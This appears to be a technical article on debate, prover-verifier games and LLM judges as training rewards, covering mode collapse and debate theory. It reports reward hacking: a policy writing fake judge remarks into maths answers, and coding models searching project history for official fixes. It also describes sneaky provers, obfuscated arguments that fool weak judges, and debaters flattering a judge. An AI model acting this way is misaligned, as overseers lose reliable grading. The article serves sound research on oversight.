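# Debate, prover-verifier games and LLM judges as sources of varied training incentives

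## Training rewards, judges and three kinds of diversity

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make its answers more useful or more often right. The usual arrangement has one role and one fixed reward, with a model that answers and a grader that scores the answer. Debate, prover-verifier games and other adversarial arrangements have several roles with different rewards, so that one role is rewarded for exposing what another is rewarded for hiding. Their main purpose is to make a grader harder to fool. They also replace a single incentive with several, which might produce more varied models, depending on what is supposed to vary.

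### Learning from a score

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the model under training as a policy, a term from control problems for a rule that gives each possible action in a situation a probability. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. In each round of training, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less probable. The difference between an answer's score and the average is its advantage. In one common variant, leave-one-out, the average covers only the other answers to the same prompt.

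The grader usually gives the whole answer one score, and many algorithms then credit a sound step and a blunder in the same solution equally. The score matters only relative to those of the other answers, so training reinforces an answer that scores 0.75 if the others average 0.25 and discourages it if they average 0.9. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, though Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models no longer include it.

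Around the launch of ChatGPT, the standard training method scored answers by human preference. People compared pairs of answers to tens of thousands of prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would choose and was then used to score new answers.

When a problem has a checkable answer, developers can train without a reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward when an answer matches an answer key or passes an automated check, such as a suite of software tests. Lambert traces the method from Tülu 3, an openly documented model whose developers used it on about 10,000 prompts, to DeepSeek R1, whose developers used it at large scale to teach reasoning.

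Many tasks, such as summarizing a long document or doing open-ended research, have no answer key. For these, developers can use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model, called an LLM judge, reads the answer and its verdict is used as the reward. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert says that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more per prompt and a model's preference less than a cent, and reports that AI feedback eventually became the default. He also passes on a rule of thumb from early arguments over the method, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but bias persists, and the policy can learn to exploit it over the course of training.

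Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the grader without doing the task better. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term only for exploits that target the reward or the measurement itself, a subset of the cases where a system satisfies an objective as written but not as intended. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that learned to insert remarks into its maths solutions that were written as if they came from the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this about 90 per cent of the time, and the behaviour was associated with high reward for wrong answers.

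A policy can't persuade an answer key as it might a judge, but it can search for the key. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models problems in an environment sealed against leaks, and nearly every model still tried to recover the solution, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui attributes them to a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments, where such searches had worked.

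### One wrong solution under four reward rules

An invented example shows how much the reward depends on the arrangement. The policy is asked for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 40 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. It writes a fluent solution that averages the two speeds and gets 50 km/h. The right answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends longer on the slow leg.

Suppose a weak LLM judge accepts this solution as correct six times out of eight, but only twice out of eight when it also sees a critique pointing out the longer time on the slow leg. Kenton and colleagues turned such votes into a reward by sampling their judge eight times and using the share of favourable votes as the reward.

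| Arrangement | What does the grading | What the 50 km/h solution earns |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | An answer key | 0 |
| RLAIF | An LLM judge that sees the solution alone | 0.75 |
| Debate | The same judge, which also sees a critique | Generator 0.25, critic 0.75 |
| Prover-verifier game | An answer key together with a trained verifier | Helpful role: a penalty. Sneaky role: the verifier's score |

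Suppose the policy also wrote three less plausible solutions, all wrong, and the judge, seeing each one alone, accepts them four times, twice and never. Their rewards under RLAIF are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.25. The 50 km/h solution therefore has an advantage of 0.5, and training makes this wrong solution more likely. With an answer key, all four solutions earn 0, so none has an advantage and the policy learns nothing from this problem.

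In debate, the generator writes the solution and the critic argues against it, and both are rewarded according to the judge's verdict. The critique cuts the generator's reward from 0.75 to 0.25. How much this helps depends on how critiques affect the rewards for the generator's other answers, because each reward is compared with the average. A critic that could persuade the judge to reject correct solutions just as easily would lower all the scores together and leave the ranking roughly unchanged. It would also get just as much reward, since its reward is the share of votes against the generator, whoever is right.

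In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one OpenAI model to write maths solutions in two prover roles. They rewarded the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that did. The verifier is a smaller model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The researchers retrained it in every round on a mixture that came to include the provers' latest solutions, so the sneaky role gave it practice at detecting convincing but incorrect solutions. The aim was legibility, meaning that a weaker model or a person can tell whether a solution is right.

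One reward rule for prover-verifier training gives a wrong solution a fixed −2 in the helpful role, which is lower than almost any verifier score, and gives it the verifier's score in the sneaky role. Under another rule, which worked better, a convincing wrong solution loses as much in the helpful role as it would gain in the sneaky role. The verifier's scores are on a different scale from the judge's votes, so 0.75 does not appear in the last row of the table. Prover-verifier training also needs an answer key to determine whether a solution fits its role, while RLAIF and debate do not.

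### Opponents, equilibrium and self-play

In a zero-sum game, one player gains whatever the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one takes both coins if the faces match while the other takes both if they differ. The rewards in the debate row add up to 1 instead of 0, so the game is constant-sum. Subtracting half a point from each player's reward would make it zero-sum without changing which outcome either player prefers, so the two games have the same equilibria.

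An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, at random, because an opponent could exploit any bias. Other zero-sum games have equilibria without randomness. In noughts and crosses, two players who each follow a fixed sound plan draw every time. Opposition therefore rewards unpredictability only in some games.

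In self-play, a model trains against itself or a copy of itself in another role, as the Go program AlphaZero did. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training debaters this way, and used Go to explain why an opponent might help a weak judge. A novice cannot tell whether a single move by AlphaZero is good, but if two copies play on from that move to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score.

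Kenton and colleagues co-trained the generator and critic, using one policy for both and updating it in both roles during the same run. They kept the judge frozen. In the prover-verifier game, the grader changes too, but only between rounds. Training may not reach an equilibrium, the point where such a game would settle. Kirchner and colleagues note that with neural networks they have no formal guarantee of finding theirs efficiently.

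### What "diverse" can mean

"Diversity" can mean varied outputs from one model, opposed incentives among roles, or independent errors among graders. People want each for different reasons.

Varied outputs matter to anyone who samples a model more than once. A common way to get better answers is to sample many and take the majority answer, or keep one that passes a test, but both methods help little if the samples are all the same. On creative or contested questions, a model with a narrow range of outputs also gives all its users much the same response. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes this failure, called mode collapse, as a policy concentrating on a small set of high-reward responses while suppressing others that are equally valid.

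Metaphors for time are the standard illustration of sameness within and between models. They were the leading example in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that study in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They used a nearly identical prompt to collect 750 metaphors from 15 models, and 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. But time is a favourable case for finding sameness, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Different prompting also reliably raised the measured variety. How homogeneous models are in general remains open, partly because the original study had no human answers to compare with.

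A model's narrow output may also come from something other than a fixed reward. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed an open model family, Olmo 3, through successive stages of training and drew sixteen answers per prompt. On grade-school maths, the sixteen ended up with about as much variety as 1.3 distinct answers. The branch that learned to reason step by step lost 62 per cent of its original variety, averaged over fifteen tasks, while imitating worked solutions from just two teacher models. This was most of its total loss, and it came before any reinforcement learning. Models that skipped imitation and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. On a set of short programming problems, only 38 per cent of the drop came from reduced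 variety among correct solutions.

Opposed incentives are easier to establish because they are a property of the reward rule, so one can read them off the table before any training. They are useful because they reward one of the models for finding what the judge would miss. In the running example, a critic gets no reward from the six votes for 50 km/h until it changes the judge's decision.

Whether adding more judges can make up for a weak one depends on how independent their errors are. Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows if every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this on nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per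 cent for the best single model. A simulation with the same individual error rates but independent votes reached about 94 per cent.

Kohli estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth by dividing the number of judges, k, by 1 + (k − 1)φ, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the result is 2.18, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above about 2.6. In this test, a judge's answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, some of whom disagreed a good deal among themselves. But the estimate was also low, at 2.0, on a task closer to a training judge's work, choosing the better of two answers.

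All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. These are shared blind spots, errors that several judges make on the same cases, so a vote cannot remove them. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same problem in fact-checking, where a panel may agree on a claim because all its members missed the same falsehood. Asking one judge eight times, as in the running example, reduces the random variation in its verdicts. But if the judge tends to accept answers that average the speeds, repetition does little to lower its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts.

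A training setup can have one kind of diversity without the others. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues had a reward directly opposed to the generator's, but it learned to nitpick in the same way whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. Irving and colleagues expected optimal debate to follow a single line of argument in any case. Opposed rewards also don't make errors independent. When one model plays both generator and critic, and the judge has a similar architecture and training data, all three may mistake 50 km/h for the right answer, and then the critic raises no objection.

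Even with independent graders, the policy would still have one fixed reward. A faultless panel would accept 48 km/h every time, so a policy that always gave the same derivation of it would lose no reward. Varied outputs do not protect a grader, because a policy that tries more kinds of answer may find the judge's weaknesses sooner.

We need to know both which training arrangements produce which kind of diversity and what evidence there is in each case. The evidence matters because a finding that critics catch errors is easily mistaken for a finding that models become more varied.

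## Why a fixed reward narrows a model and when an opponent widens it

Training against a fixed reward can narrow a model in two ways. The best policy for that reward may concentrate on a few answers, and training may also lose answers that the best policy would have kept.

### The best policy for a fixed reward

Take one prompt, and let y stand for a possible answer to it. The policy gives this answer the probability π(y), the starting model gave it π_ref(y), and the grader gives it the reward r(y). Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model looks for the π that maximises

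Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the price of drifting.

Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find the maximum by rewriting this objective. Define a new policy

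π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels, leaving

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is β times the divergence of π from π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only best policy.

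*EXACT* (2026) derives the same formula, but from a condition that is easier to interpret. At the optimum, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every answer. The policy has made better answers more likely until the extra penalty cancels the extra reward.

Suppose there are three answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A and B earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0.8.

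| β | A (reward 1) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 51.9% | 31.1% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 60.5% | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 62.2% | 37.3% | 0.5% |

C is only slightly worse than the others by the grader's scale, and it almost disappears. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace this to the ratio between two answers' probabilities, in which Z cancels:

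π*(A)/π*(C) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(C)) × exp((r(A) − r(C))/β).

The ratio of A's probability to C's therefore grows exponentially with the gap in their rewards. The modest gap of 0.2 multiplies that ratio by about 7 when β is 0.1, and by about 55 when β is 0.05.

A and B earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 5 to 3 whatever β is. This protects B, but it does nothing for a correct answer that the starting model rarely gives. If such an answer began 5,000 times less likely than A, it remains so at the optimum, and GX-Chen and colleagues point out that lowering β does not help it. An answer key rewards every right answer equally, so the optimum keeps the starting model's relative probabilities among right answers.

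Without any penalty, C gets zero probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the best policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the top-scoring answers, and that neither perfect exploration nor a perfectly accurate reward would change this. The paper credited the KL penalty with preserving a model's variety, treating π_ref as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same formula but find that the penalty protects variety much less, because developers commonly set β low.

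### How training loses equally good answers

The formula describes the end point of a training run that finds the optimum. On the way there, A can crowd out B even though the two earn the same. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified learner that chooses from a fixed list of answers and adjusts their probabilities in small steps to raise the average reward, with no KL penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between A's probability and B's then changes at the rate

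p(A) a(A) − p(B) a(B)

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage. In the example, the average reward at the start is 0.96, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.04. But A's term is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.020 and B's is 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, so A pulls ahead. As it becomes more likely, its lead tends to grow faster. If two answers start exactly level, chance decides between them, because whichever turns up more often in the early samples takes the lead.

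Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, which is true of their idealised learner in the long run. But the pressure towards collapse weakens as training succeeds. Once nearly every sampled answer earns the full reward, all the advantages are close to zero, and a real training run may end well before one answer dominates. A KL penalty would also pull the policy back towards the starting ratio. Still, the effect appeared in their experiment on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded peaks. A policy trained with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, put most of its probability on one peak despite a bonus for randomness.

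An answer that has become rare is hard to recover, because the policy learns only from the answers it samples. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 per cent, a group of 16 samples misses it 85 per cent of the time. When training then reinforces a different correct answer, the missing one becomes even rarer. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that, for a similar simplified learner, the expected size of the update to an answer's score approaches zero as the answer's probability does.

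Some researchers attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, argue that standard algorithms in effect minimise the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own samples. This penalises a policy heavily for giving answers that the target distribution lacks, but only lightly for omitting answers that the target contains. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers the extreme case of a model that can produce only one of several distinct kinds of output. If the model chooses a kind that makes up a share w of the target, the divergence is −log w. For the example's target of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the divergence is 0.69 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.61 for C. The model therefore picks A, and the number of other answers sharing the remaining half does not affect the divergence.

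A language model is not restricted in this way, because it can give many kinds of answer. If it matched the target exactly, the divergence would be zero in either direction. The direction matters more for a policy that has already stopped sampling some answers. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one does not guarantee a varied optimum either. Li and colleagues added a term that matches the policy to a broader target, which raised a quality score for solutions to hard optimisation puzzles from 40.1 to 43.9 per cent. That gain in quality is only indirect evidence about variety.

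### How much variety models lose

To measure the loss, one has to decide when two correct answers count as different. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it is. Its five kinds of task are colouring a graph, reaching a target number by arithmetic, writing Python code, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients under constraints. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

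1 − Σ q(c)²

where q(c) is the share of correct answers that use solution c. Two solutions in a ratio of 5 to 3, like A and B above, score 0.47. Dividing 1 by the chance that two correct answers are the same gives an effective number of solutions, which here is 1.9. Wrong answers don't count, so a policy can't score higher by making more kinds of mistake.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three RLVR algorithms on each of the five kinds of task, using five random seeds for each combination. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. On the Python tasks, the starting model solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

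This fall in variety seems to come from the course of training, where solutions that are common early on get reinforced and rare ones drop out of the samples. The optimum doesn't explain it, because every correct solution earned the same reward. Without a KL penalty, any division among correct solutions would be equally good, and with one, the best policy would keep the division it started with. In tests on a smaller model, d'Aliberti and colleagues sampled 50% more answers, either by training for longer or by drawing larger groups, but the measure of variety still stayed below 0.02. A stronger KL penalty preserved more variety, but the model then solved fewer problems on average.

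Narrowing can also leave a model able to solve fewer problems. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a frequent pattern in RLVR in which a model is right more often on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

Large models also concentrate their answers on very few solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers per problem from each of seven large models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and the models averaged 1.17 to 1.47 effective solutions. They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each problem in a smaller set. The Python problems averaged 222 to 355 known solutions, depending on the difficulty level, and the model found between 1.3 and 3.8 of them.

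These tests measured only finished models, so they can't show how much of the concentration comes from reinforcement learning. Some of it comes from the prompt. When the researchers removed guidance from the wording of the harder algebra problems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost one more distinct solution among eight correct answers. The models also favoured different solutions. For each of the 21 possible pairs of models, four answers from each model covered more distinct solutions than eight answers from a single model in the pair did on average.

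*Artificial Hivemind* found more sameness between models, but on open-ended requests. Its researchers put 100 real user queries to 25 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The maximum similarity is 1. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company gave an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

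Answers to unrelated queries mostly had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2, but this is a low baseline because any two answers to the same query share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter baseline by comparing answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs had similarities above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of same-prompt pairs in the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers were therefore more alike than the stricter baseline, but by less than the raw similarities suggest. The study also did not isolate the cause, which need not be a reward, since Olmo 3 lost variety through imitation.

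### When an opponent rewards variety

If a model has an opponent, each answer's reward depends on what the opponent does. Let V(y) be the average payoff of answer y against the opponent's current behaviour. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the best response with a KL penalty has the same form as before, with V(y) in place of r(y). It concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. This guarantee is weak, since C also kept some probability when it fell to 0.5 per cent.

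The formula also shows that an opponent that never changes is a fixed reward, so any lasting pressure towards variety must come from how the opponent adapts.

In matching pennies, an opponent can exploit a player who favours one side of the coin. If one player shows heads 60 per cent of the time, the player who wants the coins to match can always show heads and gain an average of 0.2 coins per round. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time, and heads and tails then earn the same on average. A player who starts to favour heads therefore loses nothing until the opponent adapts, so training against a slow or frozen opponent would not keep the player at 50/50.

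Other games with opposed rewards don't reward mixing. Suppose that in the average-speed problem the critic can raise either a relevant objection or an irrelevant one. The judge accepts the correct answer, 48 km/h, seven times out of eight whatever the critic writes. It accepts 50 km/h six times out of eight after the irrelevant objection and two times out of eight after the relevant one. The correct answer is then the generator's dominant move, meaning that it earns the highest reward whatever the critic does. In equilibrium the generator always gives the correct answer, even though the two roles' rewards are still completely opposed.

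Even when the only equilibrium is a mixture of strategies, learners may not settle on it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. Suppose each new version of a model learns to beat the last one. If the first always plays rock, the second learns paper, the third learns scissors and the fourth returns to rock. Every version beats its predecessor, so the training record looks like steady improvement, but the fourth is no better than the first. Each version is also completely predictable because it plays only one move, and the moves vary only from one version to the next.

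Training each version against all earlier versions, equally weighted, slows these swings because a move that beats only the latest version earns less reward. Starting from rock, the sequence can run paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock. The runs get longer, but each makes up a smaller part of the history, and the overall shares approach one third each. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that averages formed this way approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. However, the mix exists only across the whole set of versions. Each version plays a single move, so a developer who releases only the last one gets a model that always plays the same move.

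### Why debate should make answers converge

Irving and colleagues intend honesty to be the winning strategy in debate. If it is, debate on a question with one right answer resembles the game with a dominant move. The generator gets the most reward by giving the right answer, and the critic by finding flaws in the answer it sees. Because these incentives are opposed, the generator's answers should converge. When the rules instead assign each debater a different answer, the difference comes from the assignment and is not evidence that training has made the model more varied.

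The order of moves makes convergence more likely. In matching pennies the players choose at the same time, so each has to guess what the other will do. A critic reads the solution before replying, so it doesn't have to guess, and the generator gains nothing by being unpredictable. More generally, any finite zero-sum game in which players take turns and see every earlier move has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. Debaters who write their opening answers at the same time, however, may have a reason to randomize.

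If a debate with simultaneous answers did settle into a mixture, this could be a bad sign. Suppose three misleading arguments each beat one of the others before a weak judge, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no honest argument beats them all. The debaters would then have reason to vary their arguments only because the judge was exploitable.

An opponent can still widen a model's range of answers by lowering the reward for a bad answer that the judge overrates. Suppose a starting model gives three answers equally often, and a judge gives a reward of 0.75 to a misleading one and 0.5 to each of two good ones. At a β of 0.1, the best policy gives the misleading answer 86 per cent of the time. If a critic reduces only that answer's reward, to 0.25, its share falls to 4 per cent and the good answers get 48 per cent each. The effective number of answers, including the misleading one, rises from 1.3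 to 2.2. This improvement depends on the judge accepting the critic's objection to the misleading answer and rejecting its objections to the good ones.

The argument for convergence is weaker for tasks with many good answers. A graph may have six valid colourings, and an honest critic has no objection to any of them. All six then earn the same reward, and any mixture of them can be an equilibrium. Debate therefore gives the model no incentive either to settle on one colouring or to keep producing all six. As with an answer key, small early leads can determine which solution survives.

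Metaphors and stories have no checker to guarantee such ties, so the outcome depends on whether the judge scores equally good answers equally. *Artificial Hivemind* offers some evidence that judges do not. It compares the average of 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers with scores from reward models and LLM judges. The models' scores agreed much less with the human averages among answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop would occur with any grader, because agreement tends to be lower when the ratings span a narrower range. But even a small difference in the judge's scores can strongly favor one of two answers that people find equally good. With eight votes, the smallest difference is 0.125, which, if it persists, multiplies the odds between the two answers by 12 at a β of 0.05.

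A critic may correct such a preference or strengthen it. It could object that "time is a river" is a cliché, and a judge that accepted this would lower the reward for river metaphors. The model would then move to whichever metaphor the judge scored highest after criticism, perhaps time as a thief, and could repeat that one just as often. The critic sees only one answer, so it cannot tell how often the model has used the metaphor before. The reward would penalize repetition itself only if it also depended on the model's other answers.

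## The rules and theory of debate

Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. Whether it holds depends partly on the rules of the debate.

### From question to reward

In the original game, two debaters see the same question and each states an answer. The answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and can respond to everything said before. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum.

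Suppose two debaters are asked where a traveller should go on holiday, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to decide only how long a passport takes, rather than compare everything about the two places. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, because by switching it concedes that its first answer was not the best.

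Debates take place only during training. Afterwards, the developer can use the model's opening answer without running a debate. The arguments still influence those answers, because a debater's reward in training depends on whether its opening answer withstands the opponent's arguments.

The judge often sees less than the debaters do. If a question is about a very long document, the debaters show the judge short extracts. These have to be genuine, because argument alone cannot establish a fact such as whether a coin landed heads.

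### How the rules change the incentives

Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, so that neither has to defend a false one. Experimenters often assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, which guarantees a dispute and shows directly which side wins. However, training on assigned answers rewards a model for making wrong answers convincing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their prior beliefs, which supports letting them choose. But they also found that models tend to prefer the position that suits the judge's persona over the one that matches those beliefs, so free choice leaves room for flattering the judge.

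When both debaters propose an answer, the judge compares them, so a wrong answer can win by being less bad than its rival. If both are right, the reward depends on something other than correctness, such as presentation. Kenton and colleagues instead used a generator that proposes a solution and a critic that argues against it. In one prompt, they instructed the judge to decide only whether the original solution is correct, and to reject a solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it. The generator therefore gains nothing by repairing its solution after the critique, or by citing theorems that the judge cannot check. But because the critic must argue against the solution even when it is right, the critic can win in those cases only by misleading the judge.

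If debaters take turns, the last speaker can make a claim that nobody answers. Carro and colleagues found a significant bias towards the second debater in sequential debates. Simultaneous statements remove this advantage, but then both closing statements go unanswered. A developer can also run each debate twice with the order swapped, which doubles the judge's work, or give the disadvantaged side extra points, as Go does for the player who moves second. Extra points require a judge that gives scores instead of only naming a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest checking the length of a debate by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the opinion is still changing back and forth at the end, the debate is not working.

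Whether debaters must commit to an answer in advance also affects who wins. In a small test by Irving and colleagues, debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. The honest side won 89 per cent of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74 per cent when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar.

Some questions are too hard to settle within the limit. If the judge has to pick a winner anyway, both debaters have a reason to overstate their confidence. But if either side could claim a draw at will, the debaters could avoid every difficult question. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also point out that an all-or-nothing verdict encourages a losing debater to gamble on a misleading claim, because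 it has little left to lose. If the judge gave scores between −1 and 1, a debater would lose reward by taking a gamble that lowered its average score.

### How a weak judge can settle a hard question

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a judge can settle a large question by checking only one small step. In a small version of the example, one debater, the prover, claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, and its opponent, the critic, disputes the claim. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round, the prover must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and the critic chooses which half to challenge.

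| Disputed range | Prover's count | Prover's counts for the halves | Critic challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 1–8: 4; 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 9–12: 2; 13–16: 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 9–10: 1; 11–12: 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9: 1; 10: 0 | 9 |

The judge checks four additions and then sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so the critic wins. The prover could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but the count for at least one of the two halves would still have been wrong in every round. A prover that gives the true count can answer any challenge. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would take 20 rounds and the judge would still test only one number.

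The judge never looks at the range from 1 to 8. It can accept the count there because the critic would have won by finding an error in it, but challenged the other half instead. The debaters need opposed rewards because, if the critic gained nothing by exposing an error, its silence would not be evidence that the count is correct.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, gives the argument a general form. Let q be the question and H the judge, a procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the judge can settle the questions in the class P. If a model offers an answer x and the judge only has to check it, the judge can settle the questions in NP. Sudoku is an example, since a completed grid is much easier to check than to find. If a critic then replies with y,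 the prover can force a win only if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play correctly answers every question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes finding the best move in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and many experts believe it is far larger than NP.

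Irving and colleagues call this comparison an analogy. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The natural protocol also fails if the steps involve chance. In a debate about a simulation with random events, a prover could pick every event so that each step looks plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. The critic would then have no single faulty step to point to.

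### Obfuscated arguments

A critic with limited computing power may be unable to find the wrong half. Barnes described this difficulty in 2020, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a very large number that is the product of two primes. The prover claims that the number is prime. The fast Miller–Rabin test shows both debaters that this is false, but it does not reveal a factor. RSA encryption relies on how hard it can be to find one.

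The prover divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Suppose there are ten ranges and the claim is false for only one. Neither debater can tell which, so the critic has to guess and is right one time in ten. Over three rounds of splitting, the critic picks the false claim every time in only one debate in a thousand. In the rest, the judge examines a true claim and the prover wins even though its answer is false.

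The judge could let the critic win just for insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same of any long and correct argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation emerged in Barnes's experiments without anyone designing it, and they consider it a likely outcome of training in some settings.

### Writing out the whole argument

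*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption of unlimited computing. In its protocols, an honest debater does not need much more computing than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however large the problem is. If a model drafts a contract, for example, a person reads the same small number of sentences whether the contract is ten pages long or a thousand. The results also cover human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next, and the researchers formalised the main theorem for that case in the proof assistant Lean.

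The protocols avoid obfuscation because the prover must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time. An honest critic can then check the steps and point to a wrong one. In the example of the large number, the prover could no longer make claims about whole ranges and would have to go through the possible factors individually, which could take too long for any computer.

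This also limits the method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare it to requiring a programmer to document every piece of a program thoroughly enough to answer any possible objection. Debates that split a claim and expand only the disputed part avoid most of this work.

An opponent may not always be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover for computations that can query an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

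### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

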